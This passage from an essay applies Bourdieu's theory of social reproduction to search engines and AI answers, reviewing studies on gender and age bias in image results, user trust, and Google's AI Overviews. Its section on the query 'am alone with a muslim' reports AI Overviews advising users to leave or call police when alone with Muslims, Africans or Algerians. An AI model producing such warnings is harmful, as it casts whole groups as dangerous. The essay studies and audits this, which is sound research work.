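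The query "person" has a simpler benchmark because about half of all people are women. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for the word in the main language of 37 countries, then repeated the test three months later with 52. They counted the men and women in the first 100 results and compared the counts with an index of women's position in work, education, health and politics. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results, with a correlation of 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. The index therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men made up about 90 percent of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30 percent in Belgium.

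The Hungarian results showed a gender gap that does not exist in the population. They may still have reflected a real inequality, because men hold most public positions and also appear in most of the pictures. If so, inequality in pay and power affected the results of a query that mentions neither. This would support the carriage claim better than a shortage of women in pictures of chief executives does. But countries also differ in their languages and in how many web pages exist in each language, and either could affect the results. The counts were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the two rounds for the 30 countries included in both.

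### Women shown as younger than men

Age is the best example of an invented difference. In a 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues used almost 1.4 million pictures and videos to compare how old women and men looked on five platforms: Google, Flickr, IMDb, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger on every platform, although census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men looked older in Google's images.

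Coders may have underestimated women's ages because of makeup or photo filters, so the researchers also examined pictures of celebrities, whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures on IMDb and 5.35 years younger in a set of Google images. But film studios may hire younger women and older men, and the researchers had no workforce data to check whether the pictures reflect the industry accurately. They did have census data for ordinary jobs, but the ages in those pictures were estimates, and the comparison was only by industry because no census figures give age by gender for each occupation. The evidence that the pictures show an age gap that doesn't exist in the workforce is therefore strong but incomplete.

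The age gap tended to be wider in jobs with higher status, which is relevant to Bourdieu because an older face can suggest experience and authority. The correlation was 0.08 with status as rated by 1,002 Americans, 0.11 with an official measure of prestige and 0.11 with median earnings. Each measure accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the age gap (the square of its correlation). The earnings test also overstates the certainty of its result, because it matched the same pictures from 2020 with earnings for each year from 2015 to 2022. The prestige test counted each of 532 jobs once, and its result was still statistically significant. The pictures do seem to show a hierarchy of age and status, but someone looking at the results for a few jobs would be unlikely to notice it.

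### What the pictures do to beliefs

To test whether such pictures influence people, Vlasceanu and Amodio chose four occupations that most Americans have never heard of: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). They showed 130 people pages of pictures for each occupation. Some pages had nine men for every woman, as in the Hungarian results for "person," and others had equal numbers. Before seeing the pictures, most participants guessed that a man was more likely to do each job. After seeing the male-dominated pages, participants named a woman as more likely in 31 percent of answers, compared with 58 percent after the balanced pages.

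The male-dominated pages hardly changed people's first guesses, so most of the difference came from the balanced ones. This fits better with the idea that biased results help inequality persist than with the idea that they make it worse. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, the researchers replaced the balanced pages with pages on which 70 percent of the people pictured were women. Participants' beliefs then shifted toward whichever gender was more common in the pictures.

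Participants also chose between a man and a woman applying for each job. They picked the woman more often after seeing a balanced or mostly female page than after a mostly male one. The choices were hypothetical, and participants could base them only on the pictures and their own stereotypes. Some may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, since they answered the same question before and after seeing the pages.

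In their 2024 experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans run their own searches. One group looked up 22 familiar occupations each on Google Images and uploaded a picture for each one. Another did the same on Google News but uploaded descriptions, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale of strength from 0 to 1, the image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. There was no detectable difference between the news and control groups.

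That average effect is small, but the effect was much larger for some jobs. For example, the news group rated "model" at −0.32, or moderately female, and the image group rated it at −0.62. The researchers also measured how quickly participants paired women with the arts and men with science, a common test of unconscious associations. Three days later, only the image group still showed a stronger association than the control group. This is one of the few signs that an effect might last, but the researchers call the result suggestive, and psychologists dispute how reliable such tests are.

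The 2025 age study by Guilbeault and colleagues had a similar design, with 459 participants estimating the average age of people in each job. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same job. But participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thought of nurses as young women may have picked a young woman. The control group, which saw no pictures of the jobs, also guessed that people in jobs they considered female were younger, by 2.15 years. This gap was about 0.84 years wider in the image group, and that difference is a better estimate of what the pictures added.

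In the same study, participants gave older "ideal" hiring ages for jobs associated with men. These answers came from the control group, so they show an existing association between gender and age, not an effect of searching.

Rohrbach and colleagues ran two experiments on politics with 1,388 participants. In the first, 304 Americans and 303 Britons spent at least 20 seconds looking at what appeared to be Google results for their own lower house. The pictures came from Swiss and Australian results so that participants would not recognize the people in them. Some pages showed equal numbers of women and men, and others showed nine men for each woman. Participants estimated women's share of seats before and after seeing the page. After adjustment for their first estimates, the male-dominated page lowered estimates by 10.99 points in the United States and 11.58 points in Britain compared with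 the balanced page.

People who saw the balanced page gave estimates close to the truth, while those who saw the male-dominated page guessed about 11 points too low. However, the male-dominated page was more extreme than Google's actual results, in which women made up, on average, between a fifth and a third of the people shown. The experiment shows that pictures can distort beliefs about parliament, but not that Google was distorting them by this much.

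In the second experiment, 781 Americans saw pages that also varied the share of nonwhite politicians. The researchers dropped the first estimate, in case it had influenced the later one, and still found similar effects. Pages with few women lowered estimates of women's share by 11.5 points, and pages with few nonwhite politicians lowered estimates of nonwhite politicians' share by 10.6. Estimates for nonwhite women fell significantly below the real figure only when the page showed few women and few nonwhite politicians.

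Dividing the change in people's answers by the change in the pictures makes results from three of these studies roughly comparable. The first row comes from the experiment by Kay and colleagues described earlier.

| What people judged | Change in women's share of the pictures | Change in answers | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of familiar jobs | 100 points | 7 points | 0.07 |
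| Women's share of seats in parliament | 40 points | 11 points | 0.28 |
| Whether a woman is more likely to do an unfamiliar job | 40 points | 27 points | 0.68 |

The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that pictures influence people most on subjects they know least about. If so, Bourdieu's theory would predict that the effect differs by class. Anne has met engineers and judges at her parents' table, while Marc may have seen such people only on a screen, so the same page of results should affect his idea of these jobs more than hers. None of these experiments tested this, although researchers could easily do so by asking participants whether they know anyone in each occupation.

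### How much of a real change reaches beliefs

Combining the audit and the first experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how far search passes on a real inequality. In the audit, one additional point in women's share of seats went with 0.50 points in the results. In the experiment, a 40-point difference in the pictures changed estimates by about 11 points, or 0.275 for each point. Multiplying the two gives:

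change in belief = 0.50 × 0.275 × change in real share ≈ 0.14 × change in real share

If women's share of seats rose by 10 points, their share of the pictures would rise by 5 points, and someone who saw the new page instead of the old one would give an estimate about 1.4 points higher. By the same method, Google's shortfall of 5.8 points for the US Senate would lower estimates by about 1.6 points.

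The calculation assumes that the difference between countries also describes what happens within one country over time, although a country's pictures may take years to change after it elects more women. It also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a 5-point change in the pictures has an eighth of the effect of a 40-point change. The experiment included only Americans and Britons, who gave their estimates immediately. With the much smaller effect that Kay and colleagues found for familiar jobs, the figure would be 0.035 instead of 0.14.

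The assumption of a single exposure may matter most. People search many times, and nobody knows whether the effects add up or fade. If each page moved a person's belief 27.5 percent of the remaining way toward what the pictures show, and the person forgot nothing and learned nothing elsewhere, ten pages would move the belief about 96 percent of the way (1 − 0.725¹⁰ ≈ 0.96). The share of a real change that reaches beliefs would then be 0.50 × 0.96, or 0.48. If the effect instead disappeared by the next morning, the lasting share would be close to zero.

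For inequality to persist through search, beliefs must also affect who wins seats. No one has measured this step, but a generous assumption gives an upper limit. Suppose each point by which people underestimate women's share lowers that share by a full point at the next election. With a figure of 0.14, a 10-point shortfall would lead to one of 1.4 points at the next election and 0.2 at the one after. With 0.48, it would lead to 4.8 points and then 2.3. In either case the shortfall shrinks unless something else maintains it, such as party selection or unequal childcare. On these assumptions, search results that reflect reality could slow a decline in inequality but could not sustain inequality alone.

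This limit does not apply to invented differences. Google's pictures showed women as younger than men even in industries where women were older, so a change in the workforce would not necessarily change the pictures. If an invented difference affects careers, it could keep affecting them indefinitely. The age gap may therefore matter more for reproduction than the shortage of women in pictures of parliament, even though it is less visible.

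### Whether users take results as neutral

To establish misrecognition, researchers need evidence of how people understand the selection of search results, not just evidence that the results change their beliefs. Someone who has never heard of perukers and sees pictures of nine men and one woman doing the job can reasonably guess that most perukers are men, and may do so knowing that a search engine selected the pictures.

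Surveys suggest that a substantial minority take search results at face value. The *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 27 percent of search engine users in 2024 thought that being listed in search results made a website accurate and unbiased, up from 20 percent in 2018. But 62 percent thought that some of the listed sites would be accurate and others would not, and the rest did not know or had not thought about it. This is the question closest to Bourdieu's claim, and most users gave an answer he would not have predicted.

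People did less well on a practical test, in which Ofcom showed them a page of Google results for "walking boots" with the top four links marked "sponsored." Only 51 percent said that these links were there only because someone had paid. About a quarter thought they were the most popular results, and a similar share thought they were the most relevant. Mistaking a paid position for a sign of merit is a clear case of misrecognition, although it involves advertisements rather than the ordinary ranking. People over 65 answered correctly much more often (59 percent) than those aged 16 to 24 (37 percent). Class made little difference, as about 40 percent of all users were confident that they could recognize advertising but failed the test, compared with 43 percent of manual workers and unemployed people.

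General trust in search engines is high but harder to interpret. In a separate poll of UK adults, Ofcom found that 59 percent of users always or mostly trusted the information they got from search engines, compared with 19 percent for social media. People may trust a search engine because it usually gives them the right opening hours, without having a view on whether its pictures of professionals are neutral. The questionnaire in *Data set of a representative online survey on search engines* has separate questions on whether Google is "fair and unbiased" and whether the information people find through it is correct.

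People mostly click on results near the top, but this may not mean that they trust those results more. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which 3,196 Americans saw search results for questions about Covid-19, in random order. They clicked on one result and rated how trustworthy one or more of the results were. With each step down the page, the odds of a click on an accurate result fell by 16 percent, but ratings of trustworthiness did not change. Only 2.6 percent of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, even though it was always near the top.

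These participants seem to have used the ranking to save effort without taking it as a judgment of quality. That counts against a simple version of the recognition claim, in which users defer to whatever comes first. But the researchers point out that their participants leaned left and mostly supported vaccination, which would have helped them spot false claims about vaccines. Being asked to rate trustworthiness may also have made them more critical than they are at home. The experiments concerned statements that can be true or false, and a person who sees through a false claim about vaccines may still not ask why every "professional" on a page wears a suit.

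Making users more suspicious does not necessarily help them tell accurate results from false ones. In the third experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues put a banner at the top of some pages warning that the reputation of the sources was unknown. The banner lowered people's trust in accurate results, but the researchers could not establish whether it also lowered trust in false ones.

Noticing a bias might not protect people from it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* cites experiments in which the few people who detected bias in search results shifted their opinions further in its direction than those who did not. It suggests that they trusted the ranking to be objective because most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer usually appears first or second. But the researchers could not randomly assign participants to notice the bias, so those who noticed it may have shifted further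 because they had read more of the biased pages. Some experimental evidence supports the trust explanation. When researchers temporarily broke people's trust in the ranking, biased results influenced their voting preferences significantly less.

Overall, the evidence supports recognition for a minority of users and for some features of a page, such as paid links, but not the stronger claim that users in general believe results are neutral. Bourdieu's theory is most relevant to pictures of social groups. Researchers have shown that these pictures change people's beliefs, but not that users accept the pictures as natural.

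To test this directly, researchers could show people a page of image results for "professional" filled with suits and ask them to explain in their own words why the pictures look as they do, before anyone mentions bias. They would tell half of the participants beforehand how photographers, web authors and engineers had shaped the results. Later they would ask everyone to choose clothes for an interview or to judge an applicant in overalls. If knowing how the results were shaped reduced the pictures' influence, participants had probably been taking the results as neutral. If it made no difference, the pictures may influence people through familiarity alone, and misrecognition would not be needed to explain their effect.

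### From beliefs to jobs, votes and schooling

The experiments also provide some evidence on the first step from changed beliefs to unequal social positions. Rohrbach and colleagues asked participants how electable women were compared with men, and whether officials cared what people like them thought. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case participants' estimates of the share of women in parliament. Through its effect on those estimates, the male-dominated page lowered women's perceived electability by 0.17 on a scale from −5 to 5, and people's sense that government listens to them by 0.19 on a five-point scale.

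These effects are small. The researchers assigned the pages at random but not the estimates, so some other difference between people with high and low estimates could explain part of the link. They also disclose that they changed some measures from their registered plans and left out some of the hypotheses. However, in the second experiment they also asked about electability in two other ways, including a ranking of eight named candidates, and found effects in the same direction.

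The electability result suggests one way inequality could persist without misrecognition. Some voters who would like to elect a woman vote for a man because they expect other people to reject her, which the political scientist Regina Bateson calls strategic discrimination. These voters may consider the situation unjust and still help maintain it. The finding on government is also ambiguous, because a woman who sees a page full of men and concludes that politicians do not listen to people like her might withdraw from politics, as Bourdieu would expect, without accepting the arrangement as fair. The pictures changed Republicans' estimates of who sits in Congress but did not make them feel less heard.

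For hiring, the study that comes closest to testing a working tool examined ChatGPT rather than a search engine. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity and apparent ethnicity. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then asked the model to score these and several thousand other résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men.

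The differences in age are clear, but they had a tiny effect on the scores. Each year of age added about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower an applicant's score by about 0.06 points out of 100. That could matter if an employer ranked thousands of nearly identical applications by score and interviewed only the top few. Real applicants also supply their own ages and work histories, so a model would generate fewer of these details. The test shows that the association between women and youth can enter a hiring process, but no employer used these scores to hire anyone.

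None of these studies followed people into a real hiring decision, election or choice of school subject, and the longest follow-up was three days after exposure. The full reproduction claim therefore remains untested. Rohrbach and colleagues call for data from actual elections and for studies that follow people over time. The experiments make the claim plausible by showing that pictures can influence beliefs and hypothetical choices, but the calculation above suggests that any effect of mirrored results on inequality would be limited.

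A long-term study would have to be very large. Suppose that 20 percent of girls in a group of schools choose physics, and that a year of balanced image results would raise this to 21 percent. Researchers would need about 26,000 girls in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need still more if they assigned whole schools to each group, because pupils at the same school influence one another. They would also have to install software on pupils' devices to alter the results, with the consent of the pupils and their parents.

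Researchers could also study changes that search companies make on known dates, which would cost less. If Google rebalanced the gender mix in its pictures of engineers in one language several months before another, researchers could check whether applications to engineering courses changed earlier in countries that use that language. They would need saved copies of the results from before and after the change, and evidence that prospective students had seen them. To test Bourdieu's theory, they should also record parents' education and occupation. If the change made the most difference to students who knew no engineers, search results would be partly making up for what some families cannot pass on. If students from educated families responded most, the change could widen the class gap in applications while narrowing the gender gap.

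## Applying the analysis to AI-written search answers

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a page of pictures or links. Google now places a written answer above the links for many queries, and a chatbot may give no list. The four claims still apply to these answers, but each needs different evidence.

### Who reads the answers

Google offers AI-written answers in two forms. An AI Overview is a summary that appears automatically above the ordinary results. AI Mode is a chatbot within Google Search that takes follow-up questions. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, users can scroll past an AI Overview but cannot turn it off, and attaching a photo or file to a query switches them to AI Mode.

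AI Overviews have about 2 billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries from March and April 2026. Google counted over 75 million daily users of AI Mode in October 2025. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in the same month, though only some of them were searching. Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that users were seeking information in about a quarter of messages.

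Many people who read an AI-written search answer don't click through to a source. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the gap, because Google shows them mostly for questions, which people can often answer from the results page anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026) note in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* that causal evidence is still limited. The trend may also have turned, since the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports in *ChatGPT Will Not Kill Google* that click-through rates fell throughout 2025 but have risen a little in 2026.

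Small publishers have lost the largest share of their visits from search. Slashdot's *Publishers Are Losing Google Traffic As AI Answers Replace Links* (2026) cites an Axios report that Google Search sent publishers 34 percent less traffic than a year earlier. Over two years, small publishers lost 60 percent of their search visits, medium ones 47 percent and large ones 22 percent. If a small and a large publisher each started with 1,000 visits, they would now have 400 and 780, and the small publisher's share of their combined visits would have fallen from half to about a third.

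Google said in August 2025 that total clicks from Search had stayed stable over the year, though Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025) observe in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* that the company gave few details. Google's claim and publishers' reports of lost clicks could both be true if clicks moved from publishers to shops, forums and videos. Changes in ranking may also have contributed to publishers' losses.

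### Carriage in sentences

A written answer can rank people or opinions through its wording and tone, as well as through the sources it cites. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, examined AI Overviews and ranked results on "15-minute cities," a planning idea in which residents can reach shops and schools within a quarter of an hour. Conspiracy theorists claim the idea is a scheme to control people's movements. The researchers found that 12.5 percent of the AI Overviews presented false claims about the idea as one side of a legitimate debate. One referred to "critics" who focus on control. Bourdieu would have considered the choice between "critic" and "conspiracy theorist" an exercise of symbolic power, and a count of positive and negative words could easily miss it. The ranked results had faults too, so they are not a neutral standard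 of comparison.

Researchers therefore need to code what each answer does, such as whether it describes a group as dangerous, what it tells the user to do, what it puts first and which pages it cites. They also need to run each query many times, because the answers vary. If a phrase never appears in 30 runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that it appears in fewer than about 10 percent of answers.

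### Origin in ratings and rules

Part of a written answer's style comes from preference training, the stage at which raters compare draft answers. Developers fit a program to these choices that gives each draft a score, r. For two drafts, A and B:

probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose raters choose the more formal of two equally accurate drafts 60 percent of the time. The difference in scores is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers train the model to write answers with high scores, but penalize it for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of a formal answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the raters' mild preference would take a model from writing formally half the time to doing so about 98 percent of the time.

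This makes one test of a pattern's origin easier than it was for image labels. Some companies release versions of a model from before and after this stage of training, so researchers can give both the same queries. If a pattern appears only in the later version, it came from the later training rather than from the web text. Outsiders can't run this test on the version of Gemini that Google uses in Search.

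Some developers also publish rules for their models' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In these documents the companies state many of their values openly, so researchers don't have to guess at them from labels, as Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya did with Google. The documents are evidence of what a company intends, which may differ from what its model does. Raters applying a rule that asks for an objective tone must still decide what sounds objective. Researchers could ask people from different class backgrounds to apply the same rule to the same drafts. If their choices differed consistently, the raters' upbringing would affect the answers even though the rule is public.

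Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains how the company chooses links for its answers and checks their accuracy. But when users complained in July 2026 that Google gave different kinds of answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor, the company attributed the problem to the websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

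A Munich court had disagreed in June, ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google could be right about where the content came from and still be responsible for publishing it.

### Recognition and reproduction

A list of ten links shows users that there are other pages to read, while a single answer makes this less obvious. Users may therefore be more likely to take the answer as neutral, although Google labels it as AI-written and links to sources. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper that draws partly on Bourdieu, suggests a reason: people adjust their trust to a speaker's competence and motives, which is harder when they can't tell where a statement came from. Researchers could test this by showing different groups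 the same paragraph as an AI Overview, a page from a named website or a forum comment, then asking how far they accept it and whose view they think it is.

Professionals still disagree about the status of AI Overviews. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) describes a study of more than 600 articles that found that Google, technology journalists and search marketers portray the feature in markedly different ways. This counts against any claim that everyone has accepted the new format as natural, but it provides little evidence about ordinary users.

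Written answers could also contribute to reproduction in a way that pictures rarely do, because people can copy the words. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that, by late 2024, companies had used AI to help write as much as 24 percent of the text of their press releases. They also cite an experiment in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' prose toward Western styles. If such changes last, they would be evidence of cultural reproduction. To establish social reproduction, researchers would also need to show that people who don't write this way lose jobs or marks. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that researchers must compare any change in language with what would have happened without AI.

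### "Am alone with a muslim"

On August 20, 2026, the information retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra came across an Instagram post about Google's AI Overview for the query "am alone with a muslim." In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reports that he got the same kind of answer himself and saved a screenshot. When he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu," the results did not seem harmful in the same way.

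Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports that other users saw an answer advising anyone "feeling unsafe or facing an emergency" to leave the area or call 911, and recommending that they treat the Muslim person with "standard human respect." The answer about an Israeli described the person as "an individual, just like anyone else."

Journalists ran their own comparisons. Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African" and were advised to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, 2026). They got similar advice about an Indian. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the advice for a Brit was to offer tea and remark on the weather. The German broadcaster DW also found warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men, according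 to Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026). In France, the contrast between the answers for a Frenchman and an Algerian drew attention, and Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) covers the accusations of bias there.

Google agreed on X that results for such searches "aren't what they should be" and said that it was working on improvements. It added that results vary a lot from search to search and that the warnings were not limited to any one group. In its reply to Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's publication, Google also singled out the word "alone." That word could explain why Google gave warnings, since people who mention being alone with someone may be in danger. But it can't by itself explain a difference between the answers about an African and a Brit, because both queries contain it.

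The answer about Muslims later changed. Islam Channel reports that the new version described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe" and no different from being alone with anyone else. The new answer also mentioned the controversy. Similar problems may have continued elsewhere, though. On October 2, *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, reported answers that suggested ways to have a pleasant time with a Belarusian but advised assessing the threat and finding a crowded place when with an Avar, a member of a people from the North Caucasus.

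Outsiders could not tell why these answers differed. Mitra thought that location, time or the individual user almost certainly affected them. He also suggested that Google might be picking at random among several possible answers instead of always using the most likely one. Outsiders also could not see how many people had received the warning, what standing instructions the company had given the model about safety, or whether engineers had later retrained the model, changed an instruction or blocked particular queries.

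### Two analyses of the same answer

The random variation makes single screenshots hard to interpret. Suppose Google returned a warning in 40 percent of runs for every religion. Someone who searched once for "muslim" and once for "christian" would still have a 24 percent chance (0.4 × 0.6) of getting a warning only for "muslim", and the same chance of getting one only for "christian". If a thousand people tried it, about 240 would get each result, and the screenshots that fitted a familiar prejudice would probably spread further. But several newsrooms found similar contrasts, which makes chance alone a less plausible explanation.

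A disparity audit could settle this. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 religions and nationalities, use several wordings, and run each query repeatedly from fixed locations in a clean browser. If the true warning rates for two groups were 40 and 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 runs of each query to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to space out the runs, because Google might reuse a stored answer, in which case 80 runs could amount to a single observation.

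The audit would report each group's warning rate with its margin of error, and it should include "a person" as a baseline. If "a person" and "a Muslim" both triggered warnings in 40 percent of runs but "a Brit" never did, Google would be exempting the Brit from a general caution rather than singling out the Muslim. The results would also help assess Google's defense, since warnings can appear for many groups but far more often for some than others.

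A Bourdieusian reading would start with the wording. The advice to show "standard human respect" implies a reader who is not Muslim and might need reminding, and it would seem odd in an answer about a Brit. The answer about tea is also a stereotype, but one that British people often joke about themselves. In this reading, these differences would be signs of who counts as an ordinary neighbor and who has to be explained.

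The theory also suggests that the warnings may follow the ethnic hierarchy of each country, since French users noticed a contrast with Algerians and Russian journalists noticed one with Avars. However, the people who ran these tests probably chose groups they expected to be treated badly. Researchers could check by asking about Algerians, Avars and Indians in French, Russian and English. If the same groups received the warnings in every language, the warnings would not be following national hierarchies.

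The two approaches might differ most on the corrected answer. If warnings disappeared for every group, the audit would show no disparity. On the reading, describing a Muslim as "safe" could still be objectionable because it responds to a suspicion that nobody raises about a Brit. Researchers could test this too by counting how often Google uses the word unprompted for each group. But people who searched after the controversy may have wanted this reassurance, so researchers should wait until the news coverage has subsided.

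Few people are likely to type "am alone with a muslim" except to test the system. Google made a similar objection in July to a child-safety report on its AI features, dismissing the test questions as "ambiguous and contrived" and unlike real use (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). The objection is fair against claims about how often users see such warnings, but weaker against the claim that the system associates some groups with danger. Researchers who make the second claim should still look for the same association in ordinary queries, such as how to welcome an Algerian neighbor.

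For now, the case reasonably supports carriage, at least for a few days in August, and leaves origin open. It gives some evidence against recognition, because users, including the Palestinian-American imam Omar Suleiman, immediately saw the answers as prejudiced and said so in public, though people who accepted the answers would have had no reason to post. Nobody has tested whether the answers affected how anyone was treated.

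### Class and taste in language models

The August case concerned religion and nationality. Two 2026 studies are closer to Bourdieu's subject, but they tested language models without a search engine.

In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reproduce how taste varies with social position. They described each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US arts survey to a model by age, race, sex, education, income and surroundings. They then asked the model to answer as that person and say whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music, from opera to rap. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 15 times each, which gave 554,940 simulated sets of answers.

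The researchers compared each set with the real person's answers using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the genres liked by at least one of the two that only one of them liked. If a woman liked country, gospel and classic rock, and her simulated counterpart liked those three plus jazz, blues and pop, the distance would be 3/6, or 0.5. They also examined which of the 136 possible pairs of genres people tended to like together, and how taste varied with class, age, gender and race.

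The simulated people liked too many kinds of music, and the models badly distorted which tastes went together. Ma and colleagues also found that the models revived outdated links between class and taste and exaggerated differences by gender and race. These findings complicate the idea that a model reproduces the society it learned from. Its hierarchy of taste may come from old criticism, fiction and perhaps sociology textbooks, and may no longer match how Americans listen. Similarly, the age gap in pictures of workers did not exist in the workforce.

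The sample is less impressive than its size suggests, because 60 answers about one person still describe only one person. The models date from 2025, and the researchers used one style of prompt. Still, the survey gave them a record of real people's tastes to check the portrayals against, which Rama and Airoldi's interviews with chatbots in assigned roles could not provide by themselves.

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied style instead in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions from communities they took to be of lower or higher status. They gave GPT-5 and three smaller models the first 25 words of each text, asked the models to write the rest, and compared the results with the originals on 94 measures, such as word length and pronoun use. Some prompts only requested a completion,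 others asked the model to match the style, and others also stated the writer's status.

The models adapted only slightly to the writer's style. When told the writer's status, all four exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than real lower-status writers and longer words than real higher-status writers. Mistral and Qwen, two of the smaller models, also wrote longer texts for higher-status writers, although real higher-status writers wrote shorter posts. A preliminary test with longer openings suggested that the models imitate higher-status style better.

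Bassignana and colleagues inferred writers' status from the topics they wrote about. They looked for lower-status writers in forums about poverty and frugality, and for higher-status ones in discussions of hobbies such as golf and sailing, and cited Bourdieu to support this choice. But rich people can be frugal, and someone asking for help with debt will probably write "I" more often than someone reviewing golf clubs, whatever their class. The differences they found were also small. By one common measure of reading difficulty, the two groups' Reddit posts differed by only 0.14 of a school grade.

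Researchers could repeat the landlord's deposit experiment with AI-written answers, asking the question in both Anne's official vocabulary and Marc's everyday words. Besides having lawyers grade the advice, they should check whether Marc could follow it. Equally good advice in language he found difficult would still favor Anne, as school did. But Marc can now ask a chatbot in private to explain "statutory" as often as he likes.

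### Separating the search product from the model

Mitra's case and the ADM+S Centre's research on 15-minute cities concern answers that Google showed in Search, while the studies of taste and style and the earlier test of résumés written by ChatGPT concern only models. A search product adds retrieved pages, standing instructions and filters, any of which could remove a model's bias or introduce a new one. Researchers can begin to separate these effects by entering the same query in three places.

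| Pages in the ordinary results | AI Overview | Model without search | Likeliest source of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain warnings | Warning | No warning | The retrieved pages |
| Contain no warnings | Warning | Warning | The model's training |
| Contain no warnings | Warning | No warning | Google's instructions, or pages the user does not see |
| Contain warnings | Warning | Warning | Unclear, as either source would be enough |

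Each result should be a rate over many runs. The version of Gemini that outsiders can query may differ from the one that writes AI Overviews, in which case a warning missing from the public version would be weak evidence about the model in Search. Google could run the same test on the actual system, removing its instructions one at a time.

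## Reporting the findings and choosing a remedy

Google's answer about being alone with a Muslim changed after the publicity, although nobody outside the company knew what had produced the original answer. Whether such a change counts as a remedy depends on the problem the researcher identified.

### What each analysis recommends

When a disparity audit reveals a gap between groups, the remedy is to close it. Engineers can reorder pictures until each group's share matches a benchmark, or retrain a system until it makes mistakes equally often for every group. In a reproduction analysis, researchers also ask who sets the categories, whether a label should exist at all, and whether correcting the output would leave the underlying inequality unchanged.

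| Finding | Remedy after a disparity audit | Remedy after a reproduction analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Google labels adult women "girl" more often than it labels adult men "boy" | Retrain until the rates match | Decide whether the system should guess strangers' gender, and let the people it describes help write the list of labels |
| Pictures of chief executives show too few women | Move pictures of women up the page | Also find out who supplies the pictures, and whether companies appoint more women |
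| "Professional" returns only suits, with women and men in equal numbers | None | Add nurses, teachers and engineers in their working clothes |

Equalizing errors can also fail to help the group with more errors. Google's gender labels differed from the tags on the test photographs more often for Asian men than for white men. Engineers could remove this gap by improving the labels for Asian men or by making those for white men worse. Both changes would pass an audit that reported only the gap.

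Using Bourdieu's theory does not guarantee a different remedy from the one an ordinary audit would suggest. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya recommended that designers make equal predictions regardless of gender, race or age, which an ordinary audit could also have suggested. They also asked for guidelines that state which categories of results a search algorithm should return. Such guidelines would make the categories public, but the company would still choose them.

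Equal predictions can themselves cause harm. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish four ways image labels can harm a social group. Labels can present the group's boundaries as natural and fixed, stereotype its members, demean them, or erase them by failing to recognize them or what matters to them. A remedy for one harm may cause another. If a system labels a picture of women marching for the vote "people," "walking" and "street," it avoids guessing anyone's gender but leaves out the reason for the march.

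### Blocking the word "gorilla"

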